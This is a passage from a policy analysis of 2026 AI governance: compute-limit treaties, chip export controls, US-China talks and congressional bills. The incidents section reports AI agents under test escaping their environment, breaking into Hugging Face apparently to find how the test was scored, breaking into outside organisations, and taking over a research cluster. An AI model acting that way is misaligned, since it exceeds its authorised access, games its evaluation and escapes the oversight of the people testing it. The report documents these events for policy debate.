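The table applies the lowest and highest of these rates to a limit of 10^24 operations. For each rate, it shows how large a training run would be needed today to match what the limit permits later, and how far the limit would have to fall to keep capability constant.

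| Years after the limit begins | Threefold: equivalent run today | Threefold: limit needed | Sixtyfold: equivalent run today | Sixtyfold: limit needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 |

At the slower rate, developers under a fixed limit would need a little over four years to legally match what 10^26 operations, California's threshold, can achieve today. At the faster rate, they would need less than 14 months.

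Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that an international agency have the power to keep lowering the limit. At the slower rate, the agency could do this for several years, but at the faster rate, it would have to reduce the limit below 10^22 early in the second year, which would ban runs that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

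The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken too. After three years at the slower rate, the 16 chips could reach the forbidden capability in less than two months, down from four years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold. An agency that reviewed its limit once a year could fail to notice such a jump until someone had already used it.

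Both rates describe a period when researchers were free to look for improvements and had plenty of chips to test them on. Progress would probably be slower under a treaty that restricted both research and chips. The table shows roughly what would happen if a treaty limited training but not research, which is why the draft restricts research too.

### Checking ideas and researchers

Rules on research are the weakest part of the plan. Inspectors can count chips, and a large cluster of them needs a building and a power supply, but a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard, and nobody can take the idea back once others have learned it. It would also be hard to define which research to prohibit, since a method that improves a medical model may also improve a general one. Scher and colleagues want the prohibition to be narrow, but concede that it may have to be "somewhat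 broad within AI".

Proposed enforcement measures include interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research.

A restriction would be easier to enforce because few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of the best into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. But Stalin could not learn from this how far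 they had got, and Flyorov's inference did not stop them.

Barnett lists several ways research rules could fail. Researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments might keep inspectors out of classified laboratories, whether or not they had anything to hide. And if AI systems can do the research, interviewing human experts will achieve much less.

He thinks governments would need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. A six-month cap on training could probably work without such limits, but a ban lasting decades, which Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, would depend on them almost entirely. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the treaty.

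### Chip export controls as a test

Governments have never tried to enforce a treaty like this, but since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. That effort gives some idea of how well governments can control where chips go and who uses them.

A 2023 US rule restricted chip exports to other countries when the chips were for a company headquartered in China, but it did not expressly mention companies that rented computing power over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, now maintains that the 2023 rule covered such arrangements all along. If so, BIS did little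 about widespread violations for three years.

BIS addressed the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.
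- The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group that works as one, and it also covers chips that an operator later switches to such customers.
- Data centres that already serve these customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American companies.

The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is 47 times the computing power that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. On the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 operations. The rule may keep Chinese companies from renting enough computing power for frontier training, but the limit would be far too high to enforce the treaty's ban.

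BIS also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it had never enforced. The repeal removed an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American export policy has therefore become stricter about chips used for training and looser about finished models.

### The Megaspeed case

Enforcement can be slow, as it was with Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that the company bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, a figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records, and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, $4.6 billion would buy nearly 150,000 of them, more than a frontier training run may need. Megaspeed probably bought fewer chips than that, since some of the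 money would have gone on servers and more expensive chips.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to listed companies and should expect a refusal. By then the case had become a political scandal. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry calls the accusation groundless.

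Nobody has proved that Megaspeed broke the rules. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without stating that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is investigating but has not charged it. Still, about two years passed between the start of the inquiry and the listing. A frontier training run takes months, so a treaty enforced at this speed would catch violators long after they had finished training.

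Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that BIS had left out of the listing a footnote that normally extends such bans to chips made abroad. The omission would matter a great deal, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's AI processors. BIS replied that supplying any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now illegal. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely supports BIS, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

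The government has also chosen to allow many chip sales to China. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. But approvals on this scale are better evidence of what Washington wanted than of what it could detect.

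Congress may tighten the rules through the annual defence bill. Proposals circulating on 1 December included a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding some chip restrictions. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Barnett recommends a stronger check, in which a tamper-resistant mechanism on every new chip must confirm the chip's location before the chip will work.

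Export controls are an imperfect guide to whether a treaty could be enforced. They are harder to enforce in one respect, because Chinese authorities have no reason to help, whereas a treaty would give inspectors access. But export controls can work even when some chips get through. If a tenth of the restricted chips reach China, the controls still slow Chinese developers down, while under a treaty the same number of chips might be enough for a forbidden training run.

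### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024), they reached no concrete agreement.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Later that week President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House did not say what would count as an incident.

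Neither leader had shown much interest in going further. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but did not propose a limit on building it. According to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

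On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

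Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both governments honour the agreement, it restricts how armies use AI but not what developers may train. It resembles the narrow agreements Koonin favours on matters such as autonomous weapons, AI-designed pathogens and attacks on nuclear command systems.

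Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly accepted any limit on AI development. China's latest safety framework lists the danger of models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape from test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training. But the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that the framework is guidance rather than law.

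Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. In the United States, only state laws require frontier developers to make such reports. McGuire thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

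The people who drafted the treaty also expect to start small, with transparency and confidence-building measures. As one step, Barnett suggests that the two governments tell each other where their largest AI data centres are, which would give inspectors a place to start. The agenda Bessent described does not include this exchange.

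## What the incidents, warnings and elections of 2026 changed

Before July 2026, a legislator could say that AI had done nothing very alarming outside a laboratory. By December, AI agents had broken into real organisations, heads of AI companies had asked for a slower pace, and Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in an election in which AI was an issue. These events should have moved governments towards limits on research if doubt about the danger was the main obstacle. If the main obstacles were instead fear of China and the number of people who can block a bill, Congress should have passed very little despite much discussion.

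### The break-ins

In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share models and code. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seem mainly to have been looking for information on how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

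Nobody has reported damage anywhere near the $1 billion that California's law treats as catastrophic. The break-ins therefore partly support the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected failures to appear while the stakes were low. But OpenAI had not released the model involved, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier four days later.

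Wiblin, in *The Congress that could decide AI*, thinks the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did the most to build support in Congress for action. The timing of one bill fits that view. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The FRONTIER Act came out on the same day, but it grew out of a draft from June, so the break-in can't have prompted it.

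### Congress in September

When Congress returned on 14 September, the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing on frontier AI and said Congress must act if the President did not.

*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Speaker Johnson told NBC he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but that he wanted to meet with company heads first. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that companies that thought the frontier was moving too fast should slow down themselves.

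Trump rejected the warnings. He called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Some Republicans disagreed with him. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session on AI, and Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina objected to the word "hoax", though he wanted regulation to start with the industry. Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said that Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development". Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who wants to ban superintelligence. Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent, but their proposals ranged from mandatory incident reports to a pause in advanced AI development.

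The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, but they had not published a text. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, report that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a smaller bill requiring an AI "kill switch" that companies, not the government, would control. A single senator can block a bill under that procedure by objecting. Kennedy thought an AI bill could not otherwise pass before the midterms, and probably not until the new Congress sat.

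No federal law on frontier models came out of the September debate. The main response from Washington was the voluntary White House Accord.

### "I don't mind guardrails"

Five days after the elections, CBS broadcast an interview in which Trump sounded more flexible. He said he would work with Democrats on AI safety and did not mind guardrails, but did not want regulation to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

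This was less of a change than it seems. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) had already reported in mid-September that Trump was not against some guardrails, a day before he posted that a smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* (Lautier) gives more of the exchange. Asked about company heads who put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%, Trump replied that the risk was not as real as people said and that the Justice Department could manage it. Lautier concludes that Trump accepts only guardrails that nobody has written yet.

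The administration's reaction to a Utah bill supports that reading. Early in 2026 Doug Fiefia, the Republican state legislator who later objected to a freeze on state laws, proposed that developers of the largest models publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The bill would not have limited training. The White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but it died in the state senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so sponsoring the bill evidently didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him.

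Trump's condition about China also rests on a doubtful claim. He told CBS that China had no guardrails, but China has required a security assessment for certain public AI services since 2023. If he meant that no published Chinese rule limits training, he was right, but the same is true of the United States.

### Europe and the states

The European Commission could respond to the break-ins without a new law. Since August it has been able to demand documents and information from developers and fine those that fail to supply them, though it may not have these powers over a model that has never been on sale in Europe.

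American states may also move before Congress does. The elections gave Democrats six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats also took five attorney general's offices from Republicans. Several of the new attorneys general have promised to enforce existing law against AI companies, but the pledges WilmerHale lists concern matters such as pricing algorithms and misleading marketing. Enforcement in those areas would make AI companies more careful about their products but would not restrict frontier research.

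### What voters were asked

Surveys found a lot of hostility to AI in 2026, but the wording of the questions makes it hard to tell how much of it concerned catastrophic risk. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, an NBC exit poll asked voters how much data centres had influenced their vote for Congress. Crowell & Moring and Lau and colleagues say the question was about "AI and data centers". If the question did cover both, a voter worried about extinction and one worried about an electricity bill would have given the same answer.

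The table compares that poll with others. The researchers who ran the August survey describe its results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | How much data centres (or AI and data centres) mattered to the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% a "major" factor |
| NBC exit poll, November | Whether the voter would oppose a new data centre in the community | 76% would |
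| Survey of 1,000 adults, August | Reasons for opposing data centres, in people's own words | 28% environment, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or the industry, 10% utility costs |
| Polls quoted by Wiblin | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 67% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| Polls quoted by Wiblin | Whether the government should keep AI safety rules even if development slows | About 80% yes, including almost 80% of Republicans |

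Only the last two questions concern the pace of development, and neither mentions catastrophe. Wiblin's 80% closely matches the result of a spring 2025 survey in which Gallup asked about rules for "AI safety and data security". Someone who mostly wanted companies to protect personal data could have said yes. Support for keeping rules is also weak evidence of support for a pause.

The Future of Life Institute asked a more direct question in a survey of 2,000 American adults, published with its superintelligence statement in October 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, and people may readily agree with a proposal they have never had to weigh against anything else. Still, the survey is better evidence of support for limits on research than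 any of the exit polls.

### What the elections were about

AI was not the main reason Democrats won. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, with voters unhappy about prices, tariffs and the war with Iran. Wiblin, who would like AI to have mattered, ranks it only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres favoured the local Democrat for the House by 48% to 25%. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for party and ideology, but that doesn't show data centres changed anyone's vote.

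According to WilmerHale, the AI issues that candidates in both parties campaigned on were jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. These concerns are separate from the fear of catastrophe, though they can overlap with it. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for AI safeguards, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represented both rising energy prices and voters' "fear" of losing their jobs to AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one.

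These concerns can still restrict frontier research by accident. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against data centres, by Talking Points Memo's count, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a construction ban in Ohio. Enough of these measures would make training slower or more expensive, because it needs data centres. They might also push construction to other states or countries. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres overseas.

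A legislator could satisfy most of these voters without doing anything about catastrophic risk. For example, making data centres pay for their own electricity would address the complaint about bills but wouldn't stop companies from training their next models.

### The bills that would reach research

Several federal proposals would do what none of the instruments in force can do, which is let the government stop or delay frontier development.

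| Bill | Effect on research | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Pauses advanced AI development until the government has a safety agency, and bars the release of superintelligence | Before both chambers since September |
| FRONTIER Act, original version (Obernolte, Trahan) | Lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Before the House since July, with 11 co-sponsors by mid-November |
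| FRONTIER Act, revised version (Trahan) | Adds disclosure and audits for AI that helps to build new models | An outline, with no full text by 29 November |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Forbids models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist | Planned |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Very little, because it covers systems offered to outside users | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

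The Sanders-Casar bill goes furthest. Basu reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating despite attempts to shut it down. If a model had to meet only one of these criteria rather than all of them, the bill might cover models that exist today, because AI already speeds up Anthropic's research and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without permission.

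The FRONTIER Act is milder and more likely to pass. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and mostly requires safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. Its duties vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The emergency power is stronger, as it would let an official halt a training run, but only if the Secretary first found that the danger was imminent. That requirement raises the evidence dilemma again. The President can also dismiss the Secretary, so a President who thought the risk was a hoax could prevent the power from being used.

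The bill had five original co-sponsors in July and only 11 by mid-November, even though those four months included Anthropic's disclosure of its own break-ins, Coxon's resignation and an election. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that Trahan had not released the full revised text, so the emergency power could still change.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how hard it is to draft a law around one incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for a company that defied an emergency order. But the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing. It came out two days after the Hugging Face break-in was disclosed, but would probably not have covered it, because the break-in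 began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Counting the votes

Democrats hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans at least 173 (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). The Senate will have 56 Democrats, including independents who sit with them, and 44 Republicans. Three House races were still open on 2 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). A Democrat led the Minnesota race by 324 votes before a recount, and the other two were Louisiana run-offs set for 12 December.

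A bill needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The table shows how many Republicans a bill would need if every Democrat supported it, and if about one Democrat in ten (6 senators or 26 representatives) did not.

| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes | Republicans needed if one Democrat in ten votes no |
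|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 | 10 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 | 57 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 | 17 |

Democrats would need 31 House Republicans to override a veto, or 28 if they won all three open seats. An override would be harder in the Senate either way, because it would take a quarter of the Republicans there (11 of 44) but less than a fifth of those in the House.

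A mild bill seems able to win the support of four Republican senators. Josh Hawley already has one with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, and Kennedy has a kill-switch proposal. Winning eleven Republicans would be much harder, and Democrats are unlikely to unite behind anything as strong as the Sanders-Casar bill. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the veto threat as a reason for Congress to write light rules.

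Wiblin suggests attaching AI measures to bills the President can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. This carries some risk, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal the law that protects websites from liability for what users post. But Congress overrode him within ten days, the only override of his first term, so a measure inside a defence bill may attract a supermajority that it would not get alone.

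Congress can hold hearings without the President's signature. Wiblin wants it to ask company staff, under oath, what models they are training, how much computing power they use, and what happened when AI agents took over a research cluster at OpenAI. The answers could provide some of the evidence that opponents of restriction say is missing.

### Who would write the law

Even if Congress wanted a law, it would have to decide which committee should write it. Among the leading bills, the FRONTIER Act gives power to the Commerce Department, the AI Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to Energy. A committee that oversees one of these departments has an obvious reason to prefer the bill that expands its responsibilities. Trahan has also defended her choice of department on principle, saying that it would keep AI safety in public view and not "buried inside the national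 security apparatus".

A special committee could avoid some of this. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked for one with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee of both chambers. Van Hollen then challenged Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea. In the House, incoming committee leaders were already resisting a special panel.

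More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. The caucus can persuade people but cannot send a bill to the floor. The same disputes over jurisdiction would probably arise for any subject that touches defence, energy, jobs and consumer protection, so they are weak evidence of anyone's views on AI.

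### Predictions and results

The explanations for the lack of restrictions made different predictions about a year like 2026.

| Explanation | Prediction | What happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| The danger looks distant or unproven | Visible failures would win support for limits | More bills and some Republican support, but no federal limit |
| Research would move elsewhere | Leaders would cite China however serious the warnings became | Johnson and Trump both did |
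| No developer can slow down alone | Companies would pause only briefly and ask for common rules | OpenAI and Anthropic did both |
| The benefits are worth the risk | The public would tolerate the danger for the sake of the benefits | Most voters expected AI to do more harm than good |
| Politics blocks restriction | Bills would stall despite public support | They stalled in Congress, while ballot measures on data centres passed |

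The first result can be read in two ways. Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and someone who believes that has no reason to change course because some agents broke into a website. The break-ins showed that developers can lose control of a test, but not that this leads to mass death. However, if any failure short of a catastrophe can be dismissed as too small, no warning could ever count against the prediction.

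The second result would be expected whether leaders sincerely fear China or are using it as an excuse. Nobody restricted frontier research in 2026, so the year's events don't show whether restrictions would have made it move elsewhere.

The leaders who refused a slowdown in September talked far more about beating China than about curing diseases. This is some evidence against the view that they refused because of AI's benefits, though politicians who value those benefits may talk about China because it is the more persuasive argument.

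The ballot measures on data centres are the most interesting political evidence. A ballot measure has only one stage, so no committee chairman or president can block it, and voters got nearly everything they asked for. But data centres are local and visible, so these results don't show that a measure on training runs would have passed.

Several predictions cannot be tested until the new Congress meets. One is that Trump's opposition will prevent any binding rule, which can't be judged until a bill reaches his desk. Basu expected in September that the deadlock would probably last until early 2029, whoever won the midterms. Another is that Democrats will lose interest in AI safety once they have power. WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda in January, but the early votes described in The Korea Times concern health care costs, and voters who were angry about prices may insist that Congress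 address those costs first.

It is also too early to tell whether members of Congress fear their voters more than the industry's election money. Some evidence will come from whether the Republicans who called for a slowdown while campaigning still support one, and from what happens to Trahan's bill. The incidents of 2026 will have changed more than the language of the debate if she reintroduces the bill with the emergency power intact and its co-sponsors still support it.
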